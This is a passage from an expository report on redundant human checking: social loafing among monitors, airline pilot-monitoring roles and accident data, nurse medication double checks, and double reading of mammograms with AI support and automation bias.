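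That verdict fits badly with the 2018 finding that pairs had an advantage when they expected individual feedback, and with the clear gains from blinded inspection in 2024. The 2016 experiment found no significant advantage for pairs, but its data are compatible with a large one. Several small studies like that would leave the benefit unproven without showing that it is zero.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment from Macquarie University in Sydney, in which 198 people spent 32 minutes looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This agrees with the Berlin results on blinded checks, which came from a different laboratory and a different task. The experiment does not show how either kind of pair compares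 with one person.

There are no field tests of loafing in monitoring. Industry still relies on two-person checks, and *Check Mate*, a paper by the safety consultants Watson and Sides, remarks that people trust these checks despite a lack of evidence. Cymek told Brewer Gillham (2023), in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that the robot study's main limitation was its laboratory setting and that the next step was to test skilled workers in their normal jobs. Her colleague Linda Onnasch expects the loss of motivation to be much greater there, because shifts are longer and nobody is watching the workers.

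The laboratory effect could underestimate how much professionals loaf, but it could also overestimate it. Professionals are trained, their reputations and sometimes their own lives are at stake, and people loaf less on tasks they value. Only field data would settle the question.

### Sagan's guards

Loafing is also part of Scott Sagan's argument that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities.

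He gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats the whole system. For example, each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, so a larger force is more likely to include one. The second is social shirking, his name for what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility and social loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which an organization takes greater risks because it trusts its backups. Uber's decision to drop its second operator and add cars seems similar, except that the company trusted its software rather than a backup.

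The Berlin experiments bear only on shirking. In the 2016 experiment, the drop from one person to two was 19 percentage points, from 78% to 59%, so Sagan's assumed loss of 15 points was not too pessimistic for people in that situation. But the uncertainty range for that drop is about 2 to 37 points, and the blinded inspectors of 2024 showed no drop. The loss depends too much on how the work is organized for a single percentage to describe it.

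His illustration makes five guards worse than one only because it assumes that the third, fourth and fifth each reduce effectiveness as much as the second. The Berlin studies never tested groups of more than two. The shouting experiment did, in effect, and found that the reductions got smaller. The first supposed companion cut effort by 18%, and four more cut it by only another 8 points. At that rate, six guards would each keep 74% of their solo effectiveness, compared with 44% under Bunn's gentler model and 0% under Sagan's subtraction. Students shouting for a few seconds are a poor stand-in for guards on a night shift, but this is some evidence that loafing levels off as a group grows. If it does, shirking alone would not make a large force worse than a small one.

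Sagan's other two mechanisms could still do so. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a security force from the three hypotheses and found support for two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is internally consistent, but it does not replace the missing measurements of how guards behave.

Bunn described ways that a larger guard force could improve or weaken security. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might make each of them more willing to fight. One traitor would be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers but would make little difference among 20. A larger force also has enough people to ensure that nobody is ever alone in a position to cause a catastrophe. But plants that expanded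 their forces in a hurry after 2001 seem to have done it partly with longer hours, quicker background checks and less training, all of which make individual guards worse.

He suggested measuring the effect of guard numbers in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, by varying the size of the guard force and having an independent team design the exercises. But the guards know when a test is under way, and Bunn expected that to suppress the shirking that Sagan was worried about.

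## Airline cockpits: one pilot flies, the other monitors

In the Berlin plant experiments, partners did the same job in silence, and each checked less than a person working alone. Airlines have one pilot fly while the other monitors, and they require the two to talk. The monitoring pilot can take over the controls at any time. Uber's second operator is not known to have had a brake, and Tesla's passenger-seat monitor could not reach the pedals, so the cockpit is a better test of what a well-equipped monitor can do.

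### The two roles

In 2017 guidance to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration describes two roles. At any moment, one person is the *pilot flying* and the other is the *pilot monitoring*. The pilot flying is responsible for the aircraft's path and speed, even when the autopilot is on, and should avoid distractions. A pilot flying who has to do something distracting hands over control and becomes the monitor. The pilot monitoring keeps track of the aircraft's path, its systems and the instructions from air traffic control, and speaks up when something is wrong.

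The monitoring pilot is close to being a dedicated monitor, but she also reads out checklists, operates auxiliary equipment and, at some airlines, types every change of route into the flight computer. Rank doesn't determine the roles. The captain is in command and the first officer is the junior pilot, but they usually take turns flying, so the junior pilot monitors the senior one on about half of all flights.

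Airlines require the monitor to say certain things aloud, known as callouts, at set points in the flight. For example, the monitor says "1,000 feet to go" shortly before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. The most important callouts come before landing. By 1,000 feet above the ground, or 500 feet at some airlines, the aircraft should be on course and descending steadily at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If it isn't, the monitor should call the approach "unstabilized", and the pilot flying should go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

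The FAA also describes how a challenge should escalate. If the aircraft is slightly above its proper descent path, the monitor might say "one dot high", referring to the marks on the display. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and fixes it. If he does not respond to two challenges in a row, the monitor can say "I have control, going around", take over and abandon the landing. Each airline sets its own limits for callouts and takeovers. A fixed rule helps when a pilot has quietly become incapacitated, and it probably also makes a takeover feel less like a personal insult.

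In a routine handover, one pilot assigns the controls aloud, the other accepts them aloud, and they briefly review the state of the aircraft. In its letter on remote driving, Tesla described no comparable procedure for the monitor in the car when a remote operator took over.

The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003) changed the title to "pilot monitoring" to describe what the pilot does. The FAA wrote that the old term "misses the point", because accidents, studies of crews and pilots' own experience had all shown that monitoring was vital. Many airlines adopted the new title, but a pilot who also has to read a checklist and program a computer may still treat monitoring as a secondary task.

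### Who was flying in the accidents

The main accident evidence comes from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It covers 37 cases (36 accidents and one incident) from 1978 to 1990 in which the agency had found the crew at least partly responsible. The NTSB counted 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor a colleague or challenge a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 cases (84%). In 53 of the 70, the agency had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

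In one case, the captain did not work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft, and the first officer, who evidently had some idea of the problem, did not voice his concern in time. In most cases, however, the records did not show whether the monitor had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. The two failures need different remedies, because better displays and fewer distractions help a pilot who doesn't notice an error but do little for one who is afraid to speak.

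Bad decisions were especially likely to go unchallenged. Tactical decisions, such as continuing a poor approach, made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Most of these unchallenged decisions were failures to act. When a captain should go around but carries on, the first officer has no obvious moment to speak up, and she may wait, hoping he is about to do it. She may also worry that questioning his decision will look like questioning his authority.

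The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 cases, although captains fly only about half the time. The NTSB considered whether this was because captains tend to take the controls in bad weather and normally steer the aircraft on the ground. It set aside 22 cases in which such factors could have played a role. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers split the flying evenly, the probability of the captain flying in at least 13 of 15 cases by chance is about 0.4%. If captains fly 62% of the time, as they did in a later set of 60 observed flights, it is about 4%. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

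Two explanations are plausible, and both favor having the captain monitor. A first officer may find it harder to challenge a captain than the other way around. Captains may also make worse decisions when they are busy flying. In an earlier NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying themselves.

In 7 of the 16 cases with data, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. The agency estimated that only 3% to 11% of flights at four comparison airlines had newly paired crews. In cockpits, unfamiliarity seems to be a greater danger than the one raised by the Tempe crash, that two people who work together every night will come to tolerate each other's lapses. Perhaps this is because strangers coordinate less well and are slower to correct each other.

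### Errors that never became accidents

Like the robotaxi crash reports, accident files leave out most of the errors that monitors caught in time. Suppose that monitors catch 95 of every 100 dangerous errors and the other five end in crashes. An investigator would find a monitoring failure in all five crashes, even though monitors had caught 95% of the errors. Monitoring failures would be common in accidents even if monitors were excellent, so the 84% figure is not the rate at which monitors fail.

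*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations of ordinary flights made to find out how often monitors catch errors. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. He noted every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight.

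| Type of deviation | Observed | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

The other pilot made 63% of the catches, so one pilot corrected the other on only about 11% of all deviations. The rest of the catches came from the pilot who had made the mistake or from outsiders such as air traffic controllers.

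These numbers look worse than they are. More than a third of the monitoring deviations were late or missing "1,000 feet to go" calls, which an automatic chime usually made up for. In a closer look at 31 of the flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. A monitor who objected to every deviation would make the cockpit unpleasant and might be ignored when it mattered. When pilots in earlier simulator studies let an error pass, they most often said it was too minor to need a response, and next most often that they had not noticed it.

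Pilots caught more of the errors that could quickly cause trouble. They or others corrected 14 of 18 wrong settings on the autopilot's control panel and 25 of 33 lapses in communication with air traffic control, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Other researchers, who probably did not record such small deviations, reported higher catch rates of 36% on normal flights and 63% in a simulator. Catch rates are hard to interpret unless we know what the observer counted as an error.

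However, crews also let some serious deviations pass. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstabilized at some point, and nine were still unstabilized at the last point where the rules required a go-around. One of those nine crews went around. The other eight landed after getting the aircraft under control, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. The monitors omitted required callouts during the unstabilized approaches. The pilot flying may know he is in trouble but be too busy to realize how much, so a warning that seems pointless can still help him.

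The observations also support the suspicion about rank. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1% of the captain's. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or spoke up about fewer of them. In simulator research, captains tended to correct an error with a command and first officers with a hint, which suggests that differences in how they speak up explain at least part of the gap.

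Pilots also caught errors in events that would not appear in an accident file. While one aircraft was taxiing, its first officer heard a controller give another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two nose to nose, and he objected immediately. Another first officer noticed during takeoff that the captain had not switched on the automatic throttle, and turned it on himself.

The critics of the accident figures are therefore right that monitors prevent harm that nobody records. But the data from ordinary flights do not show that monitoring is highly reliable. They come from one observer, who could not see everything, and the crews knew he was watching. They also include no single-pilot flights, so they cannot show how many more errors would have gone uncorrected without a second pilot.

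### Three checks on one switch

On August 14, 2005, a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressurization system set to manual instead of automatic. Maintenance workers had apparently left it that way, and the pilots should have switched it back. According to the summary by Dismukes and Berman, the pilots missed three chances to notice: while preparing the cockpit, during the checklist before starting the engines, and during the checklist after takeoff.

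As the aircraft climbed and the air in the cabin thinned, a warning went off, which the pilots apparently mistook for one about the aircraft's takeoff settings. At 16,000 feet the captain radioed the company to report a takeoff settings warning and a problem with equipment cooling. The passengers' oxygen masks dropped at 18,200 feet, and the crew last contacted the ground before the aircraft passed 28,900 feet. The aircraft flew on by autopilot for about three hours. Greek fighter pilots who came alongside saw one pilot apparently unconscious and could not see the other. The engines then stopped, and all 121 people on board died.

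Checks like these are far from independent, so all three are much more likely to miss the same wrong setting than independent checks would be. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position on thousands of flights may look at it and see what he expects, which Dismukes and Berman call "looking without seeing". He may also answer a checklist from his memory of having set the switch a few minutes earlier. The second pilot has the same experience and expectations. Once the warning sounded, both pilots were also breathing the same thin air, so neither could serve as a backup for long. The pilots shared a cause of failure, as the two computers on the Ariane 5 rocket did.

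Monitoring problems also appear in accidents where the crew stayed conscious. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, names Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as prime examples of cases where the crew failed to notice and respond to a critical change in flight path. It blames inadequate airline procedures and poor training as well as the crews.

### Crews compared with people working alone

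To measure what the second pilot adds, researchers have to compare crews with people who fly alone. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports such an experiment, and Skitka's *Automation*, a longer report to NASA, gives the details. Of the 144 student volunteers, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. They flew four simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a moving target centered with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map.

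An automated aid signaled when the volunteers should respond. It was usually right, but it failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told the volunteers that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Volunteers could show automation bias in two ways. They made an *omission error* if they missed an unannounced event and a *commission error* if they followed a wrong instruction.

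In each crew, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Crews did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than people working alone.

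The experiment had enough people to show a large benefit from a second person, though not necessarily a small one. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two people whose misses are independent should both miss only about 10%, or 0.57 events, an improvement of nearly 1.3 events. With 48 crews, 48 solo performers and the spread of scores in the experiment, the standard error of the difference is about 0.37, so an improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up. An improvement of half an event could easily have gone unnoticed, so the second person may have helped a little, but clearly less than an independent watcher would have.

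The co-pilot's arithmetic may be part of the reason, since people monitor automation worse when they have other tasks. The aid itself may also have contributed. In a related experiment with 80 students who worked alone, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Relying on the aid made people much worse at catching events it missed, and adding a colleague who relied on the same aid did not solve that problem. The aid still improved overall performance: students gave 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with it and 83.7 without it.

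Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews and individuals who had this training made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did ordering people to verify.

Results from students with a few minutes' practice may not apply to airline pilots. A companion NASA experiment found that automation bias was a problem for professional crews too. But no pilots flew alone in that experiment, so it cannot show whether two professionals do better than one.

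### Pilots who felt accountable

In the Berlin experiments, people who expected a report on their own monitoring loafed less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar measure with professional pilots in a 1998 study. The pilots flew simulated flights in a modern computerized cockpit, with several opportunities to make omission and commission errors. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

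The researchers did find that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This is weaker evidence than an experimental effect, because the researchers did not assign that feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing.

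The two laboratories' results are compatible. In Berlin, the comparison group were students whose individual work nobody would see. Airline pilots already have licenses and careers to lose, so an extra reminder in a simulator may add little. An airline that wants more checking may get further by choosing and training pilots who take their responsibility to check seriously than by announcing that someone will review their work.

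It should also be careful about asking pilots what they checked. When pilots in the study described how they had decided, some remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

### The proposal to fly with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO, and it would reduce the number of pilots airlines need on long flights. A later step would be one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on all passenger jets.

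The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a research project on both ideas and published its conclusions in June 2025. It found that, in today's cockpits, flying the cruise with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to be as safe as flying it with two. The agency will not recommend the change without more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

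This statement means that proof is missing, not that the researchers measured a higher accident risk. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

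Besides the loss of cross-checks, the agency's main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. In these situations, the second pilot is useful more for taking over or keeping the first one awake than for catching mistakes. An airline that removed the second pilot would therefore lose more than the error-catching measured in the cockpit studies.

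A sleeping pilot is slow to take over. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Rutten and colleagues found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance in a simulator experiment, but few people took part. Crews said that when a problem cut short the time alone, they struggled to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had missed so much. The researchers thought a standard briefing might help.

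Airlines already let one pilot watch alone for part of a flight. European guidance allows the other pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes during the cruise, with 20 minutes afterwards to wake up fully before taking control. The proposal would roughly triple the time one pilot spends alone and use it routinely to save on crew.

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation can make a two-pilot cockpit safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot. Both IFALPA and the manufacturers have an interest in the question, because its members' jobs are at stake and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft. IFALPA's argument about workload is reasonable, since a lone pilot would have to do the monitor's tasks as well as their own. But its claim that no future technology could replace a second pilot goes further than EASA's findings.

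EASA now wants to focus on a "smart cockpit" that would lighten the pilots' workload and detect when one of them is drowsy or incapacitated. The technology would first have to be proven on normal flights with two pilots. Starting with two pilots is cautious, but the evidence would have the same weakness as the crash reports from Tesla's cars with safety monitors aboard. A good record could be due to the technology or to the second pilot, and airlines can tell which only if they also record the failures that the second pilot catches.

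## Second checks of drugs, mammograms and face matches

Airlines rarely record what the second pilot catches. In many breast-screening programs, however, two radiologists read each mammogram and enter separate verdicts, so researchers can count the cancers that only the second one found. The second radiologist's job is also easier than a monitoring pilot's in one respect, because she can look at the image again later. She judges something that a colleague has already judged. Nurses who check a colleague's syringe and officers who review a face match proposed by software do the same kind of work.

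### Blind and informed checks

A second check is *blind* if the checker does not know the first result, and *informed* if she does. Hospital staff call an informed check a *primed* check. A nurse primes her colleague if she says "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" The check is blind if she instead hands over the chart and the vial and asks what the dose should be.

Say that an informed checker accepts the first result without really looking in a share f of cases, and judges the rest afresh. She then catches only (1 − f)p₂ of the first person's misses, and the pair catches

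p₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − f)p₂.

When each person catches 80% alone and f is zero, together they catch 96%. That drops to 88% if the second person accepts the first result half the time, and to 80% if she always does, so her check adds nothing. Hiding the first result from her brings f to zero but does not remove blind spots the two share.

In the Berlin inspection experiments, informed checks were faster and raised fewer false alarms, but they also missed more. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the first result is wrong and how readily the second person defers to it.

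### Double checks at the bedside

In 2016, seven trained observers followed nurses around nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required two nurses to check most drugs independently, and its policy explained in detail, with a flow chart, that neither should tell the other what to expect. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing which doses had received a second check.

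The policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always had a second person check the dose, as the policory required, but that person almost never checked it independently. Errors were about as common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71). Both rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could involve several. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, a double check was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

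This is weak support for primed checks, but it does not show that they are useless. The interval includes a worthwhile benefit. The comparison group was small, and nurses did not skip checks at random. They may have skipped them when they were already sure of the dose. The researchers also counted errors that the policy did not require the second nurse to check for, such as giving an intravenous drug at the wrong rate.

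For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs such as vitamins and creams, the double check was optional. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests that they asked when they felt unsure. A colleague who knows that a nurse is unsure has a reason to check carefully. The difference may also arise because careful nurses ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway.

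Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, which cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found only 13 relevant studies and rated three of them as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, linked double checks to 56% lower odds of an error. In another, researchers planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Most nurses missed a wrong dose, but 33% of the double-check group caught it, compared with 9% of the single-check group. The two groups handled different drugs, which may account for some of the gap. The third study measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

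Double checks looked more effective in a 1992 trial of 129,234 doses in Australian geriatric wards, where nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That trial relied on charts and voluntary incident reports. The Sydney observers, who stood next to the nurses and used a broad definition of error, recorded errors at a few hundred times that rate, so the 1992 figures probably leave out most errors. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

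### When nurses really do check independently

Independent checks were so rare in Sydney that nobody could tell whether they worked. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published in March 2026, used simulations to test them. In each of the 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses from children's hospitals gave drugs, some of which had planted errors. One nurse checked some sets of drugs alone, and both nurses checked the other sets separately.

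Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. After adjustment the double check came out 11% better in relative terms, somewhat less than the raw percentages suggest. If the second nurse had caught her usual share of the first one's misses, the pair would have reached

1 − 0.337² ≈ 89%.

So the second nurse achieved about half of the expected gain by the raw figures, and about a third by the adjusted figure. Partners in the Berlin chemical plant also achieved roughly half.

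Part of the shortfall comes from people making less effort when they know someone else will also check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Blinding stops the second person from copying the first, but the first still knows that a second check will follow and may be less careful.

The average hides a split:

| Errors caught | Single check | Independent double check |
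|---|---|---|
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The drop among newer nurses could be chance. The gain among experienced nurses is large and brings them nearly to the 86% expected if the two checks were fully independent. Oddly, experienced nurses did worse than newer ones when working alone. The researchers concluded that independent double checks may not suit every ward or drug, and that hospitals might do better to strengthen the single check. The same results could also support keeping double checks and choosing who does them.

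Even then, it would have to get nurses to repeat on a busy ward what they did in the simulation, where the independent check took about five minutes longer per set of drugs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten checks because they are interrupted, the medication room is crowded, their workload is heavy, they think the risk is low, or no second nurse is free. Two signatures on a chart show that two people took part, but not whether each worked out the dose.

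The second nurse is usually an operator too, called away from her own patients to check a colleague's work. The sooner she agrees, the sooner she can get back to her patients.

### Two radiologists and an arbiter

A radiologist reading a batch of mammograms has fewer distractions of that sort. In Europe, the standard is that two radiologists read every mammogram and a third, the *arbiter*, decides when they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In the United States, a single reader is the norm. A woman whose images look suspicious gets a *recall*, an invitation to come back for more tests. If those tests find no cancer, the recall was a false alarm.

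Arbitration eases the trade-off between misses and false alarms that two watchers face on their own. The manager's two watchers, who each catch 80% of failures, both catch 64 of the 100 failures and disagree about another 32. A third watcher of the same quality reviews only the disagreements, about 2,000 of the 100,000 actions, and catches about 26 of those 32 failures, for a total of 90. False alarms drop to about 30, compared with 999 for one watcher alone, because a false alarm now requires two of the three watchers to make the same mistake.

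Real arbiters will do less well than this, because cases that divide two competent people tend to be hard for a third. Even so, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an analysis of the English program in which double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader would have. None of this would have helped in Tempe, because arbitration needs a decision that can wait.

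*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had each read without seeing the other's assessment. The second reader added 82 cancers and 612 recalls, which is about eight more cancers for every 10,000 women screened and six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer found.

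Hiding the first reader's result from the second reader also matters. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* describes a screening program in the south of the Netherlands that switched every month between blind and informed second readings for two years, covering 87,487 mammograms. The program caught 83% of cancers with blind reading and 76% with informed reading, so blinding removed more than a quarter of the misses. For every 1,000 women, blind reading found 0.9 more cancers at screening and led to 4.4 more recalls, or about four false alarms per extra cancer. Because the program alternated by month, differences between the women are unlikely to explain these results.

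This is the cleanest field evidence that a checker who knows the first answer catches less. Screening programs have been slow to act on it. European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but the current ones make no recommendation about it for routine screening. In Britain, the reporting software lets second readers look up the first reader's opinion.

The extra cancers may overstate the benefit of a second reader for two reasons. First, in the English analysis, the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive on average. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment of tumors that would never have caused trouble, which is called *overdiagnosis*. Second, researchers use the first reader's verdicts to estimate what a radiologist would find alone, but the first reader knew that a colleague would follow. If that made her less careful, as it did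 the newer nurses, a radiologist with sole responsibility would have found some of those 82 cancers, and the second reader's contribution is smaller than it appears.

### Letting software decide who gets a second reader

Reading every mammogram twice takes a lot of radiologists, who are scarce. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a way to use fewer. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

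Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the three published analyses of the trial:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

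Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the program found 29% more cancers. The baseline was two readings per examination, so the reduction leaves an average of about 1.12, which means only around 12% of the women still had two readers.

The cancers in the second row are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They are the closest thing to a count of missed cancers, although some grew too late for anyone to have seen them at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93) under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The data don't firmly support that headline, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether the new arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it showed that. The interval cancers in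 the AI group were also less often invasive (75 against 89) and less often large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though these numbers are small too.

The first two rows show that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. So most of the additional tumors would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps in a worse state, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so its results don't show how many tumors were of each kind.

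Fewer readings found more cancer partly because second readings were concentrated on the examinations most likely to show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same software on past Norwegian mammograms and found that 87% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. If about 12% of examinations get that score, they are about 50 times as likely to involve a cancer as the rest.

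That explains how the program could drop so many second readings without losing much. It does not explain the gain, which must come from the radiologists seeing more or recalling women more readily. The marks may have drawn their attention to things they would have missed. A radiologist who knows that an image has the top score also has good reason to take a faint shadow seriously. People in the vigilance experiments likewise reported more signals when signals were more common. Sorting examinations by risk can shift a radiologist's threshold this way without her noticing, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Because MASAI changed all of these things at once, its results cannot show which of them caused the gain.

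The Norwegian data also give an idea of how much the software's blind spots overlap with those of radiologists. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to only 45% of the interval cancers, which they had not found. The gap is partly unavoidable, because some interval cancers were not yet visible. But a newer version of the software improved only on the cancers that radiologists had already found, raising the first figure to 93.5% while the second stayed the same.

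The 45% is the useful figure for a manager choosing a second watcher, because it is close to c, the share of the first watcher's misses that the second catches. Announcements usually report a different figure. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes an evaluation on scans of about 116,000 women from English screening services, in which AI in the role of second reader detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54. These figures measure each reader alone. They don't show how many of the AI's detections a second human reader would also have made, which a health service needs to know before replacing that reader with AI.

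Software can also read mammograms blind. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send an examination to the final discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the two radiologists and the AI together did better than conventional reading. This arrangement keeps the radiologists' judgment independent but doesn't save them any reading time.

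### Radiologists with bad advice

In MASAI the radiologists could see the software's opinion, so their check was an informed one. It went well because the software was usually right. Another experiment that Sánchez reviews shows what can happen when the software is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

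| Experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than any system in clinical use produces, and no patient depended on the answers. The table compares good advice with bad, so it does not show how these radiologists would have done without advice.

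A smaller study made that comparison, with ten British screening readers examining 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found 71% unaided and 39% with the prompts. The software had left these cancers unmarked rather than giving a wrong answer, and the readers took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

Suppose the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers, and the radiologist confirms every one. Of the ten it misses, she would find about seven on her own, but about four when she sees the AI's prompts. The total found falls from 97 to 94, but the number missed doubles from three to six, much as missed defects did when the Berlin students inspected circuit boards after a robot. This explains how MASAI can report a large benefit even though individual radiologists are so easily misled. The AI's advice helps many more women than it harms, so an average hides the harm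 to the few whose cancers it misses.

In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert, so the problem is not unique to machines. Training doesn't always prevent it. Physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them deliberately flawed suggestions, although the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

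Long use of AI could weaken the human check further. After four Polish centers introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. This is a before-and-after comparison over a few months, and a change in the mix of patients might explain the drop. A health service that relies on radiologists to catch the AI's misses would still be wise to test them occasionally with the AI turned off.

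### Two people for every face match

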